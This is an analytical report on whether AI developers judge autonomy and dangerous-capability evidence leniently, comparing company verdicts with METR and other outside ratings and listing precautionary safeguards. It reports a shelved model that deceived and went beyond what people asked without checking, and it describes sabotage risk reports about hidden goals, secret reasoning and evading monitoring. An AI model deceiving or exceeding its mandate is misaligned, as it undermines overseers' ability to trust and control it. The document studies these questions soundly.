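Outsiders have scrutinized OpenAI's claims that its models fall below High for self-improvement much less than its claims that they fall below Critical. The company placed GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex below High. METR evaluated the first two, but against its own standard, which is much harder for a model to reach than High. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed no outside tester for self-improvement, as critics pointed out.

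An outsider would also struggle to check why OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November but not GPT-6.2 Sol. The High level depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers, and nobody could reproduce the company's figures for this by testing the model from outside. An outside evaluator would need records of what the agents did, how much of their work researchers kept, and how long the same work took before.

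The same problem applies to Google DeepMind. In 2025 the company concluded that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its thresholds for AI research. In October 2026 it reported that AI had not significantly sped up the company's own progress, which is close to a judgment on whether AI had reached its acceleration threshold.

METR tested a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025, but a test of one model cannot show whether progress at Google as a whole has accelerated. METR could estimate this for Anthropic only because the company gave it what METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, called "unprecedented access" to internal data. Anthropic's progress might have doubled that autumn while Google's hardly accelerated, since the companies may use AI differently or have different bottlenecks. They may also measure progress differently. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right without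 similar access to Google.

Anthropic has made important judgments without a full METR evaluation too. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it kept the model under the existing level of safeguards, which Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* calls "a non-trivial decision". METR lists 15 evaluation reports on its website, and none is about Opus 4.5, though the list is incomplete because it omits METR's summaries for the Mythos models. METR produced 12 of the 15 reports in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. None of the 15 covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI.

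### What nine agreements in ten are worth

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to cooperate with METR, so these cases are not a random sample of developers' verdicts. A company that expects an outsider to reject its conclusions has less reason to cooperate. If the developers that allow the least access are also the most lenient, this comparison would miss them.

Developers and evaluators can also easily agree when a model is far below a threshold, even if their standards differ. Suppose a developer rules out a crossing when its probability is below 50%, and an evaluator does so only below 5%. Both estimate the probabilities for four models at 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 30%. The developer's standard is ten times looser, but both rule out a crossing for the first three models and disagree only on the fourth.

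Most of the agreements between METR and the developers were on easy cases. GPT-5, with a time horizon of about two hours, was so far from automating AI research that a lenient reader and a strict one would have reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's acceleration in July 2026 was much closer to its threshold, and METR had seen the company's private evidence. This was the only case where the two sides clearly disagreed, and Anthropic's reading was the more lenient.

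One disagreement can't show that developers are generally more lenient than METR. Even if each were equally likely to be the more lenient reader, there would be a 50% chance that the developer would look lenient in the first disagreement. The record does count against the cruder suspicion that developers regularly declare models safe when a well-informed outsider would call them dangerous. METR has looked closely enough to find bad surveys, missing evidence and overconfident wording, and has still usually accepted the conclusion.

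In the table, "same" means that both readers placed the model, or the risk from it, on the same side of the line, even if they drew the line in different places. The GPT-5.3-Codex row is not one of METR's ten cases, because the outside reader was the Midas Project. The last three rows have no outside verdict.

| Model or subject | Developer's verdict | Outside verdict | Same or different | Direction |
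|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Below High for self-improvement | METR: further incremental development unlikely to be dangerous | Same, by different standards | None |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, misalignment, October 2025 | Risk very low but not fully negligible | METR: agreed | Same | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Below High for self-improvement | METR: low risk for six months if trends held | Same, by different standards | None |
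| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research, February 2026 | Risk very low | METR: agreed, but found the published evidence inadequate | Same | METR stricter about the evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.6, misalignment, early 2026 | Risk very low but not negligible | METR: agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Same | METR stricter about the evidence |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy, February 2026 | No evidence of it | Midas Project: OpenAI could not show that the model lacked it | Different on the burden of proof | Developer more lenient |
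| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Well below human engineers | METR: likely unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks | Same | METR less confident |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not treated as Critical for self-improvement | METR: not Critical | Same | None |
| Anthropic's models, risk from automated research, July 2026 | Low | METR: low | Same | None |
| Anthropic's models, acceleration, July 2026 | Progress not yet doubled | METR: plausibly past the threshold | Different | Developer more lenient |
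| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | No sustained doubling due to AI | METR's testing consistent with this, according to Anthropic | Same, by different standards | None |
| Google DeepMind's progress, October 2026 | No significant speed-up from AI | None to compare | No pair | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High for self-improvement | None to compare | No pair | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | Below High for self-improvement | None to compare | No pair | Unknown |

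## Do low outside ratings of AI companies show lenient readings?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies on safety and gave none of them more than a C+. Two other rating projects, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, have been at least as harsh. These low ratings don't show that the companies misjudge how dangerous their models are, because the raters mostly graded policies and openness, and none of them independently assessed whether a model had crossed an autonomy threshold.

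### Who grades the companies, and on what

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute collected public documents up to 3 June and sent a questionnaire to nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

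SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, grades companies only on their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 51%. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these figures may be out of date.

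Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025) scored seven companies using public information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. He endorsed his written comments more than his numbers, which he called largely judgment calls. When he announced the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked what a score of 100%, or 37%, meant.

The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI in February of breaking its own framework, tracks companies' promises. It records changes to their safety policies in one tracker and used another to grade whether they had published the frameworks they promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but neither tracker measures what a model can do.

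The table compares the Index with AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a score sheet structured similarly to SaferAI's study.

| Company | Index, overall, July 2026 | Index, risk assessment | Risk analysis sheet, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, overall, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | 26% | 27% | 44% |
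| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 34% | 17% | 32% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | 31% | 21% | 29% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 36% | 5% | 1% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | 31% | 3% | 1% |

The raters differ in how they rank the companies as well as in how harshly they score them. OpenAI is ahead of Google DeepMind in the Index but behind it on AI Lab Watch. Anthropic leads both overall rankings but has the lowest score of the five companies on the risk analysis sheet, where Meta has the highest. Where the raters agree, they are not entirely independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one area of the Index and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for another.

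### From one criterion to a score

Anthropic's 26% for risk analysis includes a mark for risk tolerance, which is how much risk of serious harm a company has decided to accept. Three equally weighted criteria make up 80% of this mark. They are whether the company has defined its tolerance in words, at least partly in numbers, and fully in numbers. Anthropic scored 25%, 0% and 0%, an average of 8.3%. The other 20% depends on how the company chose its tolerance. Anthropic scored zero for that, so its mark for risk tolerance is 0.8 × 8.3%, or about 7%.

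xAI scored 90%, 75% and 50% on the same three criteria and ended up with 57%, about eight times Anthropic's mark. But the institute found no test results on AI research in xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1, the model it assessed for the 2026 Index. Stating how much risk is acceptable earns marks on this sheet even if the company never tests whether its models exceed it.

The mark also seems unstable. A few months later, Stelling and colleagues reported that every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance. xAI may have rewritten its framework, or the scoring may have become stricter.

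Tests of dangerous abilities have only a limited effect on the overall scores. On AI Lab Watch, risk assessment has a weight of 27%, so Anthropic's 44% in that category contributed about 12 of the 27 points in its overall score. If Anthropic had scored 100% for risk assessment and the same on everything else, its overall score would have been about 43%.

Autonomy probably counts for even less in the Index. Evidence about AI research is one of five kinds of evidence under one of six indicators in the risk assessment area, which is one of six areas. If the experts had weighted everything equally, that evidence would have determined about 0.6% of the overall grade. They could give it more weight, and a separate indicator covers how thoroughly companies draw out their models' abilities. Still, most of the grade depends on other things, such as whistleblower protection, watermarks and military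 contracts.

### The Index on automated AI research

The institute gave its experts a summary of each company's published evidence about AI research. If a company had reached a verdict, the summary included that verdict and the reasons for it, but the institute did not add its own.

| Company and model | Company's verdict | Main evidence | What an outsider with access to the model could rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
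| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Threshold not crossed | No sustained doubling in the rate of progress; the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment that the model was not close to replacing research staff | Very little |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Below High, without "a plausible chance" of reaching it | Three sets of internal tasks, plus 30 public machine-learning competitions | The competitions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the alert level that precedes its thresholds | Five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a published set of research engineering problems | Most of it |
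| Meta, Muse Spark | Too limited to speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it | Tests of software engineering, machine learning and research | The public benchmarks |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None published | None published | Nothing |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, although an outsider could check much more of Google's evidence than Anthropic's. One expert praised Anthropic's tests of autonomous research. But Anthropic had not used its task scores to decide whether Opus 4.7 crossed the threshold, so those tests could be excellent without making its conclusion that the model had not crossed it any more reliable.

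Google's evidence is easier to check but covers less. RE-Bench tasks take people several hours, while Google's automation threshold concerns the work of a whole research team. Google's models could therefore become too capable for this test to be informative, as Opus 4.6 did for Anthropic's test.

One indicator in the Index is closely related to leniency. It records whether independent experts have checked a company's tests and its interpretation of the results. The institute entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. In May, METR had reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research, but that review covered Opus 4.6, and the Index assessed Opus 4.7.

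METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also shows how much raters miss when they see only public documents. According to the review, Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence. For example, METR learned privately of the miscounted survey answer, which the institute's experts could not have discovered from the published total.

Some of the companies' questionnaire answers matter more here than their grades. OpenAI told the institute that METR tests for risks from AI research, but had not directly tested GPT-5.5. It also said that outside testing finished only after the model was in broad use within the company. The model could therefore have been speeding up OpenAI's research before that testing ended. xAI, which had answered the questionnaire for every earlier edition, did not answer this one.

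### Do the test results support the verdicts?

Stein-Perlman criticized AI companies more directly in 2025, in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He examined two claims from each of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, one about biological threats and one about cyber threats. None of the six concerned autonomy or AI research.

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies published test results and a verdict without explaining how the results supported the verdict. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of the danger level. It did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Stein-Perlman thought the scores seemed to suggest that o3 was dangerous and certainly did not rule it out.

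That comes close to a conflicting verdict, but he objected to some of the six claims more than others. He thought Google's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, even though Google had not said what score would worry it. He criticized Anthropic for repeatedly pointing out that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous in biology, so Sonnet 4 could be weaker and still be dangerous.

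In 2026, OpenAI used a similar comparison to justify its verdict that GPT-5.5 was below High in AI research. It noted only modest improvements over GPT-5.4 on internal research tests. This is good evidence if GPT-5.4 was far below High, but a modest improvement could have been enough to reach High if GPT-5.4 was just below it.

Stein-Perlman's second complaint, which did involve AI research, was about elicitation, or how well testers draw out what a model can do. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained why.

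He also objected that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models only one attempt at each AI research task. Google had done the same and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. For example, a model with a 15% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts (1 − 0.85⁸). The higher figure is more realistic when a user can easily tell which attempt worked, but it overstates the model's usefulness in research where checking an answer takes as long as finding it.

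Poor elicitation makes it easier to rule out dangerous capabilities, so it could systematically bias companies' verdicts towards "not dangerous yet". But it is not necessarily a lenient reading, because a company that gets a low score and an evaluator that gets a high one have different evidence. The company would be reading leniently if it knew about the higher score and still treated the lower one as the limit of the model's ability.

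Correcting poor elicitation doesn't always change the conclusion about a model's abilities. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted that the model still lacked dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its evidence was poor. He also described his elicitation examples as "cherry-picked", because public information did not allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that poor elicitation occurred, but they can't establish how common it was.

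No company officially replied in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post. One reader defended the companies' high standards for calling a model dangerous. This reader argued that the tests did not require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model could do very well on them and still be much less useful in real work. Another reader thought companies were underrating their models and reported getting Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much influence on companies' safeguards or release decisions.

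### What companies have changed since 2025

For newer models, developers no longer make some of the biology claims that Stein-Perlman challenged. The 2026 Index records that OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology, and that Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had passed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Google still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its threshold.

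Reporting on AI research has become more detailed. OpenAI described four sets of tests for GPT-5.5, one of which used 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. Another used 20 problems that had each delayed its research by at least a day, but OpenAI still counted only the first attempt. Google ran RE-Bench using METR's software with few changes, which should make its results easier to compare with METR's.

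Companies have made less progress in explaining what the results mean. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2025), one expert complained that the reasoning linking a test to the risk was "usually absent". A year later, the institute still found that thresholds were rarely quantitative. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the STREAM reporting standard and also called for more openness, though only about chemical and biological tests.

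The grades for risk assessment do not follow these changes closely. Anthropic's grade in the *AI Safety Index* went from C+ in summer 2025 to B in winter 2025 and back to C+ in 2026. OpenAI's went from C to B to C+ over the same editions. Either the companies' practices got worse in early 2026 or the experts came to expect more.

### Why a low grade is weak evidence of leniency

Every company received a low grade, so the grades cannot distinguish companies that read their evidence leniently from those that read it strictly. Suppose the companies' policies are weak enough that low grades for all of them are likely either way, with a 95% chance if developers read their evidence leniently and an 85% chance if they read it fairly. Someone who was 50% confident that developers are lenient should then become only about 53% confident (0.95 ÷ 1.80).

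Companies can also lose marks for reasons unrelated to how they read evidence. The experts marked down the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause development, which was also the main point of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company can drop such a promise and still judge correctly that its current model is not dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

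The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. If Anthropic misread its private data on acceleration, the experts would have based their grade on that misreading. The institute also has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice, so a company with excellent private evidence could get the same grade as a company with none.

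SaferAI's scores are further removed from the evidence, because Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. The score for Anthropic's framework would have been the same if the company had announced in August that it had crossed its acceleration threshold, so these scores cannot show whether a company's verdict was lenient.

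### Where nobody could catch a lenient reading

The ratings are more useful for showing where a lenient reading could go unnoticed. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments made it hard to predict what companies would decide or tell whether they had kept their promises. The best practices of all twelve companies combined earned only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds. If a company has not specified which result would cross its threshold, critics cannot show that it ignored such a result.

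The companies with the worst grades also get the fewest outside checks. METR agreed with the developer in nine of ten cases, and all nine concerned OpenAI or Anthropic, which have the two highest overall grades in the Index. xAI, which got an F, published no evidence about Grok 4.1's ability to do AI research, so outside evaluators had no verdict to dispute.

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028 and give them unredacted versions of what they publish under the law. The auditors will check whether a company has followed its own framework. They could establish that it ran the tests it promised, but not necessarily that it drew the right conclusions from them.

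## When have developers been more cautious than their rules required?

Between May 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to models without having shown that the models were dangerous enough to need them. This counts against the suspicion that developers rule out danger whenever they can. But nearly all of these cases concerned weapons or cyberattacks. In the only case about automated AI research, Anthropic took an extra precaution but still published a conclusion ruling out the danger.

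A case counts here if the developer gave a model a higher classification, or applied an extra safeguard, while saying that the model had not been shown to reach the threshold. Developers often repeat a classification for later models, so the table includes only the first case for each developer, subject and level. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeats the company's biology precaution from a month earlier in almost the same words, so it is not a separate case.

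| Date | Model | Subject | What the rule required | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | ASL-3 safeguards if the model reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not determined that it was "sufficiently far below" | Applied ASL-3 safeguards provisionally |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biological and chemical weapons | Safeguards before release if the model reached High | Treated it as High |
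| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | CBRN weapons | Mitigations if the model reached the critical level | Added mitigations while still studying whether it had |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Cyberattacks | Mitigations if the model reached the critical level | Applied mitigations although it had concluded that the model had not |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks | Safeguards before release if the model reached High | Treated it as High |
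| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Automated AI research | A sabotage risk report if the model reached the threshold | Published the report anyway |
| August 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks | Safeguards even during development if the model reached Critical | Tightened security and paused some work |

That makes three cases about weapons, three about cyberattacks and one about automated research.

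### Weapons

Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them, according to its report *Activating ASL-3 Protections*. The safeguards included filters against a narrow class of help with CBRN weapons, and more than 100 security controls to stop anyone stealing the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

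OpenAI had mixed evidence about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company's *ChatGPT Agent* system card reports that outside testers gave it ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. On a set of hard virology questions, it did no better than o3. Experts who tried the model thought a beginner would still need laboratory skills, and that its mistakes could set back even a somewhat experienced person by months.

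OpenAI treated the model as High because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of that level. Each improvement since then looked minor, but OpenAI thought several together could raise a model to High. Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without strong safeguards.

Google DeepMind faced a similar decision a few weeks later. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached an early alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and that the company needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level. Google's security already met the standard for that level, so the new measures mainly covered how people could use the model. In cybersecurity, the model had again reached the alert threshold, and Google applied mitigations there too, although it was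 confident that the model was below the critical level.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity alarms

For cybersecurity, OpenAI had set test scores meant to give early warning, which it calls canary thresholds. Its three tests measured a model's ability to find and exploit flaws, to carry out an attack from start to finish, and to do such things consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, while earlier models had fallen short on at least one.

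OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, even though it considered passing the tests "necessary but not sufficient" for that level. It could have argued that the model was probably below High because the simulated networks had no active defenders. The improvement was also small on some tests. On the test of consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, and its predecessor, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough, scored 87%. OpenAI had chosen its warning signs in advance and acted on them when they appeared. It had no such thresholds for long-range autonomy, which is partly why its critics could dispute whether the same model needed safeguards against misalignment.

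OpenAI's next step up was much more disruptive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

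Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored.

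OpenAI's caution about Astra turned out to be right. In early August, when the evidence was incomplete, it did not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet it. OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

### Anthropic's early sabotage reports

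A sabotage risk report assesses whether a model might use its access to an organization's systems in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as by tampering with safety research. Anthropic's policy at the time required one only for a model that had crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's job.

Anthropic began writing sabotage risk reports well before it had to. In 2025 it wrote a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, although, as METR notes, it had already determined that the model was below its threshold for autonomy. Anthropic had METR and an internal team review the report, and both accepted its conclusion about the level of risk. A forum post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, called the report "a big deal as a matter of precedent". Its author was not worried about the current models, but thought no developer had previously made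 anything so close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it committed to writing a report to the AI R&D-4 standard for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. In a post quoted by NDTV, the company explained that it had known future models would be close to the threshold. It delivered the first of these reports, on Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026.

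Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gives another reason for the commitment. The company did not want its compliance to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". The commitment removes one incentive to read evidence leniently, because Anthropic can no longer avoid writing the report by concluding that the model falls short of the threshold.

But Anthropic still had to make difficult judgments about what the model could do. In the report, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals and that tests had found no sign of any. It also argues that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals, and that it wasn't good enough at secret reasoning and complex long-term planning to do much harm under Anthropic's monitoring. If Anthropic had underrated the model's autonomy, the two claims about its abilities would have been weaker as well.

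Some of the other evidence was also subjective. Anthropic believed that its training tasks were too narrow to reward a model for seeking power, but it had no precise definition of "narrow", so it asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate from 0 to 100 how much each task might encourage power-seeking. None of the tasks that Opus 4.5 managed to rate scored above 18. Anthropic acknowledged that parts of its case relied on Opus 4.6 being similar to a model that people had already used widely without serious warning signs, so those parts would not apply to all future models.

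The report also placed no new limits on the model. Anthropic was already using Opus 4.6 widely for its own research and still held that the model was below the threshold. This was a voluntary precaution, but Anthropic did not treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. None of the seven cases involved a developer classifying a model as over an autonomy threshold as a precaution.

OpenAI later proposed something similar for itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever level the model has reached. OpenAI presented its guidelines as a first version, and full safety cases as a goal it was still working towards.

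### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had been expected to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

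This does not count under the rule above, because OpenAI was acting on bad behaviour it had found, not classifying the model higher than the evidence supported. It may also have had little choice under its own rules. GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical in cybersecurity, a stronger version would presumably have too, and OpenAI had strengthened its protections against harm from misaligned models at that level.

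OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is still evidence about how it reads unwelcome results. It gave up a planned release shortly before launch, when it could have described the deception as a quirk to fix later. But the tests measured the model's tendencies, while an autonomy threshold concerns capabilities. A developer can respond to a failed alignment test by retraining the model and testing it again. If a developer concludes that a model can automate research, the same will probably be true of all its later models, so it has more to lose by admitting that the model has this capability.

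### Did the rules already demand this caution?

Some of these steps were less voluntary than they look. Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. In its announcement of Claude Opus 4, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for this model in the way it had been for earlier ones. Together, the policy and the announcement suggest that Anthropic could not have released the model under the weaker safeguards without more study.

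Anthropic says instead that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. It had decided to do so in the lead-up to the release, partly to gain experience with the safeguards before they became essential. This account can be true even if the policy also required the safeguards.

Even if the rules required the step, taking it is evidence that Anthropic read the results strictly. Anthropic had to admit that it could not rule out the danger, and a more lenient reader could have avoided the requirement by finding that the model was far enough below the threshold.

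OpenAI had more freedom in 2025 because its framework requires safeguards only for models that "reach" High, not for those that might have. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High even though it lacked definitive evidence.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI did more than its rules required for Astra. OpenAI paused a large share of its work with the model but let some training and testing continue while it was still strengthening its controls. That was more than its rules required if Astra was only High. If Astra was already Critical, OpenAI had to have adequate safeguards during development, and its framework called for a halt until it had specified them, so a partial pause was arguably not enough. OpenAI could reply that the work it allowed to continue already met its new security standard.

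OpenAI gave both the break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, so some of the caution was a response to an accident that had already happened. But OpenAI does seem to have given something up by pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the pause could put OpenAI on a different release schedule from Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

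Google DeepMind (2025) also wrote that its normal practice is to apply safety and security measures before models reach its critical levels. In April 2026 it added a new set of tracked capability levels in some areas. That July, Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, made a more limited promise when discussing the danger of bioweapons in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She said the company would not launch a model that reached a critical level without appropriate mitigations, and that none had reached it yet.

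### Why so little of the caution concerns autonomy

A developer can often address the risk of misuse by blocking dangerous questions and watching for suspicious users, while still selling the model. Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Deep Think and GPT-5.3-Codex all went on sale with their precautions in place. Safeguards like these do little about automated AI research, because the developer's own staff use the model for it. The company might have to slow its own work to be cautious there.

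That would explain why developers are more willing to classify models cautiously in biology than in autonomy, but it does not fully explain OpenAI's choices. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology requires security controls and safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls. OpenAI has treated its main models as High in biology since 2025, so it should already have had strong security. Treating them as High in self-improvement too might have required few new safeguards. Yet in February 2026 it wrote simply that GPT-5.3-Codex "does not reach" the High level in self-improvement.

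OpenAI has also drawn opposite conclusions from small improvements. In biology, it worried that a series of minor gains could add up to a model that reached High. In AI research, it cited GPT-5.5's modest gains over GPT-5.4 as a reason to think GPT-5.5 was below High. Both arguments could be sound, because OpenAI thought its models were already close to High in biology and that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching High in self-improvement.

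Another forum post, *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, described a similar gap in July 2025. OpenAI took its precaution about biology but said nothing about misalignment and did not seem to measure autonomy, even though its framework treated autonomy as relevant to misalignment. If OpenAI ran no autonomy tests, it had no score that could prompt a similar precaution.

The developers' best defence is that their models were further from the autonomy thresholds than from the weapons thresholds. A chatbot could plausibly help a novice with a weapon long before any model could replace a research team. METR agreed in 2025 that OpenAI's models were far from dangerous levels of autonomy, so there was little reason to classify them cautiously. The biological danger was also more immediate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the company had seen worrying results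 in trials of how much its models could help with biological weapons, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse them in this way.

This defence works less well for Anthropic's acceleration threshold in the summer of 2026, when the company privately thought it plausible that it had already crossed it. When Anthropic was uncertain about CBRN weapons in 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards, but when it was uncertain about acceleration in 2026, it announced that progress had not yet doubled. It followed the wording of its rules both times, since the 2025 rule required it to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, while the 2026 rule applied only if it observed or expected a doubling. But Anthropic wrote both rules, and it gave itself a much easier burden of proof in the second.

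### Careful verdicts and weaker promises

A developer can also judge its models more cautiously while promising to do less about the risks it finds. In February 2026, the month of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. Nathan Calvin of Encode later criticized the company for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz relays this criticism and another, that a separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding rules about internal use of its models, which is where automated research would take place.

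Critics had made a similar complaint before. In May 2025, the newsletter Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the day Anthropic announced the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Amodei defended both of the 2026 changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic's costly safety decisions, including its support for SB 53 and its strict biological safeguards, far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. More broadly, he argued that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing how to develop AI responsibly, and can do so more effectively than a company that is behind. Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions had been costly, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

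Weaker commitments can make it easier for a developer to give a strict verdict. Suppose a company would lose 10 units by missing a crossed threshold. If a false alarm would force it to pause and lose 10 units as well, it does best to rule out a crossing whenever the probability of one is below 50%. If a false alarm would only require it to write a report and lose 1 unit, that cutoff falls to about 9%. The company would then admit to a possible crossing much sooner, but the admission would protect people much less.

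The weaker policy cannot explain why Anthropic started writing sabotage reports early, because Anthropic committed to them in 2025, before the change. Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's promise to stop, but it also required regular risk reports, so Anthropic must now explain itself more often. The change does make Anthropic's verdicts harder to compare over time. Anthropic gives up less by announcing that it has crossed a threshold than it would have under the old policy, so such an announcement is now weaker evidence that it reads its results strictly.

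## Have outsiders ever thought the models weaker than the developers did?

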